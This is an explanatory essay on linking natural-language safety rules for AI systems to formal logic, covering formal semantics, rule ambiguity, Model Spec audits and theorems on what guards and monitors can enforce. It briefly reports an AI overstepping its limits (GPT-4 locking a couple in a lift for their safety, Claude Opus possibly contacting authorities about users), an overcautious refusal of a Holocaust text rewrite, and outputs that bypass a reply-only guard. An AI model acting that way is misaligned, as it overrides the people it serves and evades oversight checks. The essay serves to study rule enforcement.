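# Constraining natural-language systems: linking the meaning of words to formal safety rules

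## Meaning in natural language and in formal languages

The designers of a formal language fix in advance which strings of symbols count as sentences and when each sentence is true (or, in a programming language, what each expression does). The rules that determine truth or behavior are the language's formal semantics. Predicate logic, arithmetic and programming languages all have a formal semantics, but English and other natural languages developed without one. This matters for AI safety because people nearly always write specifications, which state what a system must or must not do, in ordinary words, while software can guarantee only what someone has expressed in a formal language.

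In *Using Formal Languages*, a talk on AI safety, McIlraith (2024) describes rules for a household robot carer. For example, it should make sure that the bath is between 38 and 43 degrees Celsius immediately before letting someone in, and it should not vacuum while anyone in the house is asleep. People understand both instructions immediately, but a program needs a version with only one meaning. McIlraith argues for formal languages because a machine can interpret them without ambiguity, the meaning of a long expression follows from the meanings of its parts, and they come with sound methods of inference, which never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

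### One rule in two languages

Suppose an airline gives its customer-service system the rule "refund a customer only if the flight was cancelled". With x standing for any booking, a logician would write:

Refund(x) → Cancelled(x)

Refund and Cancelled are predicates, conditions that are either true or false of a booking. The arrow means "implies", and a four-row truth table defines it completely.

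| Refund(x) | Cancelled(x) | Refund(x) → Cancelled(x) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | The flight was cancelled and the airline paid |
| true | false | false | The flight took off and the airline paid anyway |
| false | true | true | The flight was cancelled and the airline kept the money |
| false | false | true | The flight took off and the airline kept the money |

Only the second row breaks the rule. The third row tends to surprise people, since it means that an airline that never refunds anybody complies. Most customers would take the English sentence as a promise that passengers on cancelled flights get their money back. The formula doesn't include that promise. Adding it requires a second formula, Cancelled(x) → Refund(x), which in English differs from the first by little more than the word "only".

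This narrowness makes it possible for a machine to carry out the reasoning. Given the formula and the fact that a certain flight took off, it can infer that a refund on that booking would break the rule. The inference doesn't depend on what a refund or a flight is, so it would work equally well if the predicates were called A and B.

### Truth conditions, from Tarski to Montague

Linguists have tried to treat ordinary sentences in the same way. In *Formal semantics*, Partee describes the field as an approach to meaning with roots in logic, the philosophy of language and linguistics. Its central idea is that to give the meaning of a sentence is to state its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true.

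The Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave the idea its exact form. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, starts from the sentence "snow is white", which is true if, and only if, snow is white. The quoted words name a sentence, while the same words without quotation marks state a condition on snow. Tarski counts a definition of truth for a language as adequate only if it implies an equivalence of this kind for every sentence of the language.

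A language can have infinitely many sentences, so nobody can list the equivalences one by one. The solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, is to define when a formula holds in terms of its parts. "F and G" holds exactly when F holds and G holds. "For all x, G" holds when G does, whichever individual x stands for. For simple formulas such as Cancelled(x), the definition just uses the predicate again. Cancelled(x) holds of a booking if the flight on that booking was cancelled, but the definition offers no method for finding out whether it was.

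Tarski's 1933 definition of truth dealt mainly with languages whose words already had fixed meanings. In 1956 he and Robert Vaught published the version that logicians use today, in which a predicate gets its meaning only from a chosen structure, or model, which consists of a collection of objects and a record of which predicates hold of which objects. "Cancelled" may pick out the cancelled flights in one model and the even-numbered flights in another, but the same rules of inference apply in both.

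Tarski did not think this treatment would work for everyday language. One obstacle is the liar paradox. A language that can describe its own sentences as true or false can also form "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly if it is not true. More generally, he held that one can define truth rigorously only for languages with an exactly specified structure. For spoken languages, one can only approximate, by replacing the portion of interest with a specified language that diverges from it as little as possible, much as an engineer does when formalizing a refund rule.

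In 1970 the American logician Richard Montague declared that there was "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians", and he set out to show this for fragments of English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), his method rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. If "walk" stands for the set of walkers and "sing" for the set of singers, then "walk and sing" stands for the overlap of the two sets, and "John walks and sings" is true if John is in the overlap. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every model in which the first is true. In every model, anyone in the overlap is also a walker, so "John walks and sings" entails "John walks".

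The method also handles sentences with two readings. "Every man loves a woman" may mean that there is one woman whom all men love, or that each man loves some woman. Montague obtained the two readings by building the sentence in two different orders. Rules can be ambiguous in the same way. "A supervisor must approve every refund" may mean that one supervisor must approve them all, or that each refund needs approval from some supervisor. Formal semantics can express both readings exactly, but it does not determine which one the rule's author meant.

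### What truth conditions leave out

Context is the easiest omission to repair. Whether "I am happy" is true depends on who is speaking, and Montague dealt with such words by adding the context of use as an input to the meaning. Implied meaning, like the promise that customers hear in the refund rule, has proved harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers first tried to compute some kinds of implied meaning strictly from the parts of a sentence, then relaxed some of that strictness and included several contextual factors. Vagueness is also a difficulty, because a word like "cancelled" has borderline cases that its users never settled.

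In *General Semantics*, the philosopher David Lewis (1970) raised the deeper question of how words connect to the world. He criticized theories that explained English by translating it into an artificial notation, which he mocked as "Markerese". He objected that one can know the translation of a sentence without knowing anything about when the sentence would be true. The same objection applies to the refund formula, because replacing English words with predicate symbols only changes the notation until someone settles what the symbols apply to.

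Montague's approach supplies truth conditions, but critics have made a similar complaint about it. Glanzberg (2014), in *What Model Theory Does, and Does Not Do*, describes the philosopher Ernest Lepore's version. On a model-theoretic account, "Ernie is happy" is true in a model if the object the model assigns to "Ernie" belongs to the set it assigns to "happy". This leaves open who Ernie is and what happiness is, which English speakers know at least something about. Lepore argues that singling out the one model that matches reality would demand far too much, since no speaker has all the factual information such a model would contain.

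The theory's defenders answer that models were never meant to depict reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that models contain more than reality, because people also talk about imaginary and impossible situations, and also less, because they contain the world only as language presents it. For example, we speak of water as if every part of water were also water, which is physically false. The aim is to capture properties of language that hold across models, especially entailment. Other defenders still relate meaning to the world but require the speaker to know less. The reference article *Truth-conditional semantics* equates knowing a sentence's meaning with knowing how the world would have to be for the sentence to be true, which is different from knowing how the world is.

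Glanzberg concedes a good deal in his own defence. He argues that current textbooks have mostly dropped the variable models and state outright that "smokes" applies to whoever smokes. This escapes Lepore's objection but explains nothing about smoking. The mathematics helps explain words like "most". For example, "most flights are late" is true when the late flights outnumber the others. But with ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives, the theory eventually resorts to repeating the word.

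This seems good enough as a defence of a branch of linguistics, since a theory of entailment does not have to contain a theory of aviation. But it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a rule. Logic gives a complete account of "only if" and "every" but almost none of "cancelled", "refund" or "insult", and most disputes about a safety rule will be about words like these.

### How a language model produces text

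A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a given text is.

1. The program cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers.
2. It passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The results depend on the model's weights, which in large models are billions of stored numbers.
3. The last layer yields one score, z, for each token in the vocabulary.
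4. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)), where n is the size of the vocabulary.
5. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again from the top.

After "Your flight left nine hours late, so we", a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "cannot" and 0.3 to "will" (the figures are invented). The random choice of the next word then largely determines whether the customer gets a promise of money.

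A network learns its weights through training instead of having them chosen by hand. *Looking forward* (2025), an overview of linguistic theory and methods, describes how a network begins with random weights and outputs full of errors. Training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime then adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. The overview calls the result "sub-symbolic", meaning that it does not consist of words and rules.

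If the airline writes its refund rule into the model's instructions, the rule becomes more tokens at the start of the text. Those tokens change the scores, usually in the right direction, but no line of the program tests Cancelled(x) before the model outputs the word "refund". Because an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability with plain sampling, so an instruction makes a forbidden promise rare but not impossible. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens, but they choose which to exclude by probability, without checking what the tokens mean.

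The network is a fully specified mathematical function, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it, but those theorems concern weights and token numbers. To prove a theorem about refunds, someone would have to define exactly which sequences of tokens amount to promising a refund, and this definition is the same missing link between words and the world.

Whether these systems understand language is a separate and unsettled question. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, narrows it to the meaning of words and sentences and compares the inner workings of the models with the classical theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. A guarantee does not depend on the answer, because nobody can prove that a human clerk will follow the refund rule, even when she fully understands it.

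### Safety properties, guards and monitors

Even if the model contains no rule to prove things about, one can still state a requirement on its external behaviour. A run is everything a system does, in order, between start and stop. A safety property requires that a specified bad event never happens in any run. An example is "Never pay a refund on a flight that was not cancelled."

The formal term "safety property" is both wider and narrower than "safety" in everyday speech. It covers an overpaid refund as well as an explosion. It does not cover "everyone whose flight was cancelled eventually gets their money", because the payment may always arrive later, so no one can ever identify a violation. Adding a thirty-day deadline makes this requirement a safety property. A violation then happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone, so a program can check for it while the system is running.

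For rules that apply over time, McIlraith recommends linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In one of her examples, a robot helping a person from a car to the sidewalk must finish the whole sequence, because stopping halfway would leave the person in the road. The refund rule needs only "always" in front of the formula. Engineers can translate these formulas into automata, simple machines that change state with each event and can follow a run step by step.

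Two kinds of program can do the checking. A guard inspects a finished output, such as a drafted reply to a customer, and blocks it or lets it pass. How exact a guard can be depends on the rule, and there are theorems about this. A monitor checks actions one by one and can stop the next one, for instance by running between the chat system and the payment service. The choice matters because a guard that inspects only replies will miss a payment that the system makes in the background.

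### Translation, grounding and enforcement

Three steps connect the airline's English sentence to what its system does. Translation turns the rule in words into a formula. Grounding decides whether a predicate such as Cancelled(x) is true of the actual flight. Enforcement makes the system obey the formula. Any one of these steps can fail while the other two work perfectly. For example, an error in any of the three could give a customer whose flight left nine hours late a refund that the rule forbids.

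Suppose the programmer confused "only if" with "if" and wrote Cancelled(x) → Refund(x). The airline's records correctly show that the flight took off, so Cancelled(x) is false and the formula is true whether or not the airline pays. The formula therefore doesn't block the refund, and the payment program issues it. The program followed its formula exactly, but the programmer had mistranslated the rule.

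A program with the right formula refuses every payment for which Cancelled(x) is false, but it still needs a value for Cancelled(x). Suppose it gets that value from a language model that classifies customers' emails, and this customer has wrongly written that the airline cancelled her flight. The model returns "true" and the program pays. Every logical step is valid, but grounding has failed because the value of Cancelled(x) does not match what happened to the flight.

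Enforcement can fail even when the formula is right and the departure records correctly give the value "false". In this example, the airline checks the chat system's replies and blocks any message that promises this customer a refund. But the chat system can also send orders directly to the payment service, and it sends a refund order that bypasses the check.

The airline loses the same amount in each case. In the first two, the customer would have received her refund even if the airline had proved mathematically that its payment program never violates its formula.

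## Why written safety rules have no single meaning

The programmer who confused "only if" with "if" made a mistake, because the airline's rule had a correct translation. Many safety rules don't have one, because they leave open a question that whoever writes the formula has to decide. Philosophers and linguists distinguish several ways a rule can leave a question open. The differences matter in practice because a more precise definition settles the question in some cases but helps little in others.

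### Five sources of doubt

Ambiguity is usually easy to fix once somebody notices it, because the author can pick one reading and rewrite the sentence. The rule that a supervisor must approve every refund is ambiguous, and so is "do not give medical advice or instructions that could cause injury". If "that could cause injury" describes only the instructions, a chatbot may not give any medical advice. If it also describes the advice, the chatbot may give medical advice that is safe.

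A number can sometimes make a vague rule precise. McIlraith's upper limit of 43 degrees, for example, avoids the vagueness of "The bath must not be too hot." The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since little changes at 43.1 degrees, but a program can check it with a thermometer. "Do not insult users" is harder to make precise because no instrument measures insults. An author can list forbidden words or set a cut-off on some score, but the result, though precise, is a different rule and will give the wrong answer for many replies.

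Context can also change what counts as a violation. "You are an idiot" breaks most rules against abuse, unless the user has asked the chatbot for a roast. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, such a request should generally override the default policy against abuse (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). An author can write the context into the rule as a further condition, much as Montague made the context of use an input to meaning. The difficulty is then in grounding the rule rather than translating it, because someone still has to find out whether the condition holds. OpenAI concedes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

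In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Paul Grice explained implied meaning by the assumption that speakers cooperate. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver will assume that the garage is open. People who write rules rely on the same cooperation. In McIlraith's example, a household robot must not vacuum while anyone is asleep. Nobody who gave that order would accept a robot that ran the blender instead, but a formula that forbids only vacuuming allows it. The rule's writer can add blenders, drills and loud music, but the list of things to forbid has no natural end.

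Reading a rule literally can also make it too strict. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) audited 16 models against rules that AI developers had published. One OpenAI rule required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to keep to disclaimers and generic advice. The language models used as judges marked several replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. The judges followed the rule's wording, but OpenAI almost certainly wanted something else in that situation.

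In 1945, the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" to mean that new doubts about how a word applies could arise even after people have settled all the current ones. He imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size. People use the word "cat" without trouble, but no definition of it settles whether such an animal would still be a cat. Waismann held that more accurate rules can fix vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every kind of case.

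The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are doubtful. A longer definition could settle those three cases, but one written in 1958, when Hart first discussed the example, would not have mentioned delivery drones. Hart's critic Lon Fuller objected that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. A working army truck mounted in the park as a war memorial is a vehicle by any definition, but the park authority would hardly have meant to ban it.

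AI developers run into open texture whenever their products change. OpenAI lists new capabilities among its usual reasons for revising the Model Spec, and it has added rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18. Revision helps, but it often comes after the new case has appeared.

### When a formal description is shorter

English leaves a lot open, but that isn't reason enough to write everything as formulas. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that natural and formal languages suit different uses. They mainly oppose the claim, popular in the software industry, that natural language will make programming languages obsolete. But they also point out that English saves effort, because a speaker can leave out whatever doesn't matter ("any reasonable colour scheme") and whatever the listener can work out. A formal description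 has to include every relevant detail.

Task specificity measures how much a speaker cares about the details. Suppose a user has an output Y in mind and the system produces an output Ŷ. The specificity σ is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that Ŷ must carry about Y to be acceptable with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowed probability of failure. If all outputs are equally likely, σ is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible outputs minus the logarithm of the number of acceptable ones. With 1,024 possible replies, of which 256 are acceptable, σ is 10 − 8 = 2 bits. If only one reply is acceptable, σ is the full 10 bits, which is the entropy H(Y).

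Wagner and colleagues then compare the lengths of the two descriptions:

English: L ≥ σ + Δ

Formal language: L = H(Y) + R

Δ is the translation gap, the extra length needed to describe a specialized domain in a general-purpose language. R is the redundancy of the formal language, or the length beyond the minimum. The bound for English holds because no step between the user's idea and the output can add information about the idea, so if the output must carry σ bits about Y, the description must carry at least σ bits about Y too. The formal language requires a complete description whatever the task.

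English can be shorter only if σ + Δ is less than H(Y) + R, which gives a threshold:

σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ

English can be shorter than the formal language only when a task's specificity is below σ*, and even then the theorem doesn't guarantee it. With H(Y) = 10 and the invented values R = 1 and Δ = 4, σ* is 7 bits. English needs at least 6 bits for the task with a specificity of 2, against 11 for the formal language, and at least 13 for a task with a specificity of 9. An image can need a description as long as a novel. A user would need about 300,000 characters of text to single out any possible colour picture of 250 by 250 pixels.

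The threshold matters in practice only if Δ is larger than R. Otherwise, English could be shorter even for a task that requires one exact output. Wagner and colleagues expect the condition to hold because a language designed for one domain should waste little there, but this is an intuition, and they do not measure it for any real language. They also treat shorter descriptions as better and assume that the description works on the first attempt.

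The proof also has a weakness: it counts the whole of Δ against English even when σ is zero, although any output would then do and the user need not write anything. A more careful proof would probably still show a crossover close to full specificity, but the formula for its position looks less secure.

The theorem is easy to misread when applied to safety rules. If 99% of possible replies are free of insults and all replies are equally likely, "do not insult users" has a specificity of about 0.015 bits, which would normally put it far on the English side. But people want a safety rule to have an exact boundary, however much it permits, and σ does not measure that exactness. The theorem also assumes a formal language that can describe every output, as pixel values describe every picture, but it does not show that a formal definition of "insult" exists. Token numbers can describe every possible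 reply without determining which replies are insulting.

Users of the image generator Midjourney wrote longer and more detailed prompts as their sessions went on. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to misunderstandings, but they also note that people often discover what they want only after they see a result. This also affects people who write rules, because they cannot include a preference in a definition before they have it.

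### Rules in English as training targets

Developers nevertheless train models on rules in plain English. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a Princeton University study by He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), describes the best-known method, Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic published in 2022. The method starts from a written list of principles called the constitution.

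1. A model that follows instructions too readily answers a set of harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in the light of one principle, picked at random, and the model revises its answer. This repeats with other principles.
3. The developers train a new model on the revised answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a random principle. Further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

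The principles therefore affect the finished model only through the critiques and verdicts of other models. If a judge model treats "harm" as physical injury in one comparison and as hurt feelings in the next, both verdicts influence the finished model's weights.

He and colleagues used an experiment on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to show how far an interpretation can stray from a rule's intended meaning. They put the model in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. When a couple who seemed unaware of an epidemic lockdown wanted to go to the lobby, the model shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety.

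Nadeem, He and colleagues discuss a more recent case in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, their plain-language summary of the study. Anthropic had reported that its Claude Opus model might try to contact the authorities about a user's "egregiously immoral" behaviour. One of the company's principles favoured responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and reporting someone who fakes a clinical trial could count as following it. It is plausible but unproven that this principle led to the behaviour, and the researchers concede in the study that a causal link is difficult to establish.

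OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose but is written mainly for people. OpenAI describes it as a target for training and evaluation, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. Models can fall short of it because training lags behind a revision, accidentally teaches the opposite, or cannot cover every situation. They can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

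### How often models disagree about a rule

He and colleagues measured how much interpretations of a rule vary. They rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution (the company has since published a new one) as direct rules. For scenarios, they used 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answered yes or no to whether a reply complied with a rule. The researchers tested all 56 rules this way on 1,000 of the conversations.

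For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the tested cases. They disagreed most, in over 85% of cases, on a rule requiring the reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and a rule requiring it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a single dissenter among five models counts as a lack of consensus. If each model independently departed from a common answer in 13% of cases, at least one would dissent about half the time. The models also could not answer that a rule did not apply. When someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, it is hard to say whether the reply "clearly recognizes" universal equality. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably about whether a rule applies more than about what its words mean, although a rule's author has to settle both.

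The study uses the entropy of the verdicts as a finer measure. If a share p of the interpreters says yes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when all agree, 0.72 when one of five disagrees, and 1 when they split evenly.

### Remedies from statutory interpretation

Judges constrain their reading of statutes with general theories and narrower conventions called canons. He et al. turned these into 12 instructions for the judge models. For instance, the "narrow" instruction resembles textualism (interpreting a law by its wording), and the "broad" one resembles purposivism (interpreting it by its purpose). Without instructions, all five models tended towards broad readings.

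The study tested the instructions on the five rules that had divided the models most. Agreement was lowest or close to lowest when the models got no instruction. The instructions' effect varied by rule, with many improving agreement on "minimize assumptions about the user" but few on "humanity's benefit". Permitting fewer readings can increase disagreement, although the paper argues that it cannot. If eleven readings lead to a yes and one leads to a no, keeping only the latter and one of the eleven produces an even split.

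Reading strategies seem to be only part of the problem. The five models often disagreed when applying the rule on equality, but when a single model applied the rules under different instructions, its results for that rule changed the least. The models' disagreement about equality probably came from other differences between them.

The other remedy is to reword the rules, much as agencies and legislatures clarify vague laws. A small model proposed new wordings, and a search kept those that reduced disagreement among interpreters. The interpreters were all one model, Qwen2.5-32B, run with each of the 12 instructions, so these results do not show that different models would agree. The table lists shortened versions of the five rules with their average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

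| Original rule | Entropy | Rewritten rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
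| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in these versions, but the first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture. The new rule is easy to apply to it, because a response that doesn't mention torture complies. But an author who wanted the model to speak out against cruelty has lost that part of the rule. He and colleagues acknowledge that more agreement does not guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent.

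### Stress tests of published specifications

The Princeton experiments cover one rule at a time. In practice, many rules apply at once, and they can conflict even when each is clear on its own. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts on a large scale. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then used language models to write requests in which the two values conflict. In one example, a user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve costs.

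Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured or opposed the two values, on a scale from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged in more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against a written rulebook, the Model Spec, with three judge models voting on each answer. In a random sample of the scenarios, all five answers failed 1.1% of the time. This rose to 5.1% where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another, and to 9.7% in the band with the greatest disagreement. Zhang and colleagues reason that five very different answers to a request should include at least one acceptable answer, so if all of them fail, the problem is probably in the specification itself.

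The judges did not agree very well either, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). In one case, the model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One judge approved, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back like a conscientious employee. Another called the refusal a violation because the Model Spec allows users to have their own texts transformed.

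The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Guo and Wolfe (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 mostly simple prompts and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, released in 2025. In their audit, Ahmed and colleagues used each developer's own models to judge whether its models followed its rules. Anthropic's models complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

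Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that such tests cannot distinguish a defective rulebook from a badly trained model. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and the tests miss any contradiction that all the models resolve in the same way. The researchers therefore examined the text of the Model Spec itself. They kept it in natural language because they feared that translating it into logic would lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must".

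Their program split the August 2026 version into 405 rules and grouped related rules with the same level of authority, because the document already states which level prevails when rules from different levels conflict. A language model then searched each group for pairs of rules that no behaviour could satisfy together. For each pair, it had to describe a concrete situation where the two rules conflicted and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

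In one confirmed pair of conflicting rules, a developer wants only the translated text of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for another program to process. Under one rule, the assistant should leave out comments, and under the other, it should point out false premises. In another pair, the Model Spec requires the assistant to disclose that it has omitted information, but local law may require the omission and forbid the assistant to mention it.

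Another of the five is doubtful. One rule permits the assistant to be polite to avoid worsening certain worries, and another forbids flattery. An assistant that doesn't use the permission satisfies both rules.

The program found only five conflicts in 405 rules, but this is a lower bound because nobody knows how many it missed. When the researchers gave a model the whole document and asked it to find contradictions, it reported 16, and the reviewers rejected all of them.

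### What courts and moderators have

There is a good argument that rules without a single meaning are unremarkable. Societies have always relied on words like "reasonable", and social network moderators enforce bans on "harassment" every day without an exact definition. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings and other means of interpretation.

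He et al. describe these mechanisms in American law. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, and higher law overrides lower law. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone, as the Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies. Courts also follow precedent, so a ruling in one bicycle case helps settle the next. Appeal courts correct judges' errors, legislatures leave records of what they meant, and voters can replace legislators.

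AI developers have copied some of this. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority and includes worked examples of hard cases. In the tests by Guo and Wolfe, each prompt came with a short note, reviewed by a researcher, on what compliance would mean in that case. Each note was in effect a ruling on a single case. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should suffice in theory, but the notes made the grading more accurate.

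A model on its own has none of this support. If it classifies a bicycle as a vehicle in one conversation, it need not do so in the next unless the developer records the ruling and gives it back to the model. Nobody hears an appeal before the reply reaches the user. Developers could supply more of these institutions, and He and colleagues mention early work that reuses past decisions as precedents.

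But institutions tolerate errors that a safety property excludes. A court can still do its job if it orders an airline to repay a customer two years late, whereas a single wrong refund permanently violates a safety property.

Courts can also wait for cases to arrive. On Hart's account, an official who rules on whether a bicycle is a "vehicle" settles the question rather than discovering what the word had meant all along. Someone who writes the park's rule as a formula has to settle such questions in advance, for everything that might ever be brought into the park.

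## Which rules about outputs can be enforced exactly

Even if a rule classifies every text a model could produce as either forbidden or permitted, a program may not be able to tell the two apart. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint dated November 2026, proves a theorem about when a program can. The paper rests on results about logic and computation from the 1930s and 1950s.

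### The guard theorem

The theorem treats a language model as a generator, a program that turns a prompt and some random choices into a finite string of symbols. A generator is full if, for every finite string, there is at least one prompt for which it can produce that string. A policy is the set of forbidden strings. A guard reads the prompt and the output and always either passes or blocks the output. It is sound if it never passes a forbidden output, permissive if it never blocks a permitted one, and exact if it is both. Soundness and permissiveness are each easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive.

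A policy is decidable if some program can take any string at all and, after a finite number of steps, correctly determine whether the string belongs to the forbidden set. The number of steps may be enormous. For a full generator, the theorem is:

An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If a program decides the policy, it can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a string is forbidden. We run through all combinations of prompts and random choices until one produces that string. The search always ends because the generator is full. We then give the guard the prompt and the string, and its verdict is correct because an exact guard makes no errors on possible outputs. The search and the guard together therefore decide the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard.

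Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list them and reverse the guard's verdict on each, and the corrected program would decide the policy. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted outputs, so it must block infinitely many of them, and a permissive guard must likewise pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

Using a second language model as the guard doesn't help, because that model is also a program. Letting the guard make random choices doesn't help either. Amer and colleagues show that for any undecidable policy, such a guard is wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

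The theorem takes the definition of the forbidden output as given. If a developer defines an insult as any reply that scores above 0.8 on a particular classifier, a policy against insults is decidable and the classifier is an exact guard for it, even if it misses many real insults.

### From banned phrases to harmful messages

Rules about the form of a text are the easiest to enforce. A finite automaton can search for banned phrases in a single pass, taking one step per symbol. It can also take some context into account, for example by banning "refund" except where "policy" comes immediately after it. Checking that brackets are correctly nested takes a more powerful device, a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for building permitted texts out of smaller parts. Every policy defined by such a grammar is also decidable, so exact guards exist for all of these rules.

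Rules about truth can be much harder to enforce. A sentence of arithmetic makes a claim about whole numbers, using addition, multiplication and words such as "every" and "some". Arithmetic has a formal semantics, so each of these sentences is definitely true or definitely false. But Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can list all the true ones without also listing false ones. If a guard could pass every true sentence and block every false one, a program could list exactly the true sentences by generating every sentence in turn and keeping those the guard passed. No such guard can therefore exist, even though the sentences are not vague. An exact guard is possible for sentences that use addition but not multiplication, because their truth is decidable.

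Many language models write code that other software then runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem, and it makes harm undecidable too. Suppose the airline lets its model write small programs for the booking system and wants a guard to block exactly those that would delete a booking. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M, without touching the bookings, and then deletes one. The new program deletes a booking if and only if M stops, so a guard that could always tell whether a program deletes a booking would solve the halting problem.

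Henry Gordon Rice published a general version of this argument in 1953. His theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning anything, so Amer and colleagues restate it for actions. A policy is undecidable if it judges programs purely by their actions and forbids some programs while permitting others.

Harm is still easier to confirm than safety. If a program run in isolation ever deletes a booking, the tester has confirmed that it is harmful. If it hasn't deleted one yet, she has learned little about whether it will, and no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program.

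Restrictions can make the problem decidable. If the airline accepts only programs that stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from their text, a guard can run each one to the end in isolation. A rule against deleting a booking within the first million steps is also decidable, because the guard only has to run the program for that many steps. Requiring a certain layout or programming style doesn't help unless it also limits what the programs can compute.

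The hardest policies concern what a text leads its reader to do. In their preprint, Amer and colleagues imagine a recipient who can be sent any program as a message and carries it out exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A guard that recognized every message leading this recipient to a harmful action would again solve the halting problem. Nobody reads messages this way, and the researchers say the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". An AI agent that can be influenced by the documents it reads isn't necessarily such a recipient either.

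### What a monitor can do that a guard cannot

The airline can still prevent programs from deleting bookings by placing a monitor in front of the booking system. The monitor stops any program that is about to delete a booking and lets other programs run undisturbed. No guard could have predicted from a program's text what it would do, but the monitor enforces the rule exactly because it only has to check the next action.

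Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors. A program's trace is the sequence of actions it has performed so far. In this theorem, a policy is a safety property, meaning that it forbids certain traces and a violation is permanent. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite traces are forbidden. This is trivial for the policy "never perform action H", since the algorithm only has to look for H in the trace.

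The guarantee holds only if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. Stopping a program can itself do damage, as in McIlraith's example of the robot that must not stop halfway to the sidewalk.

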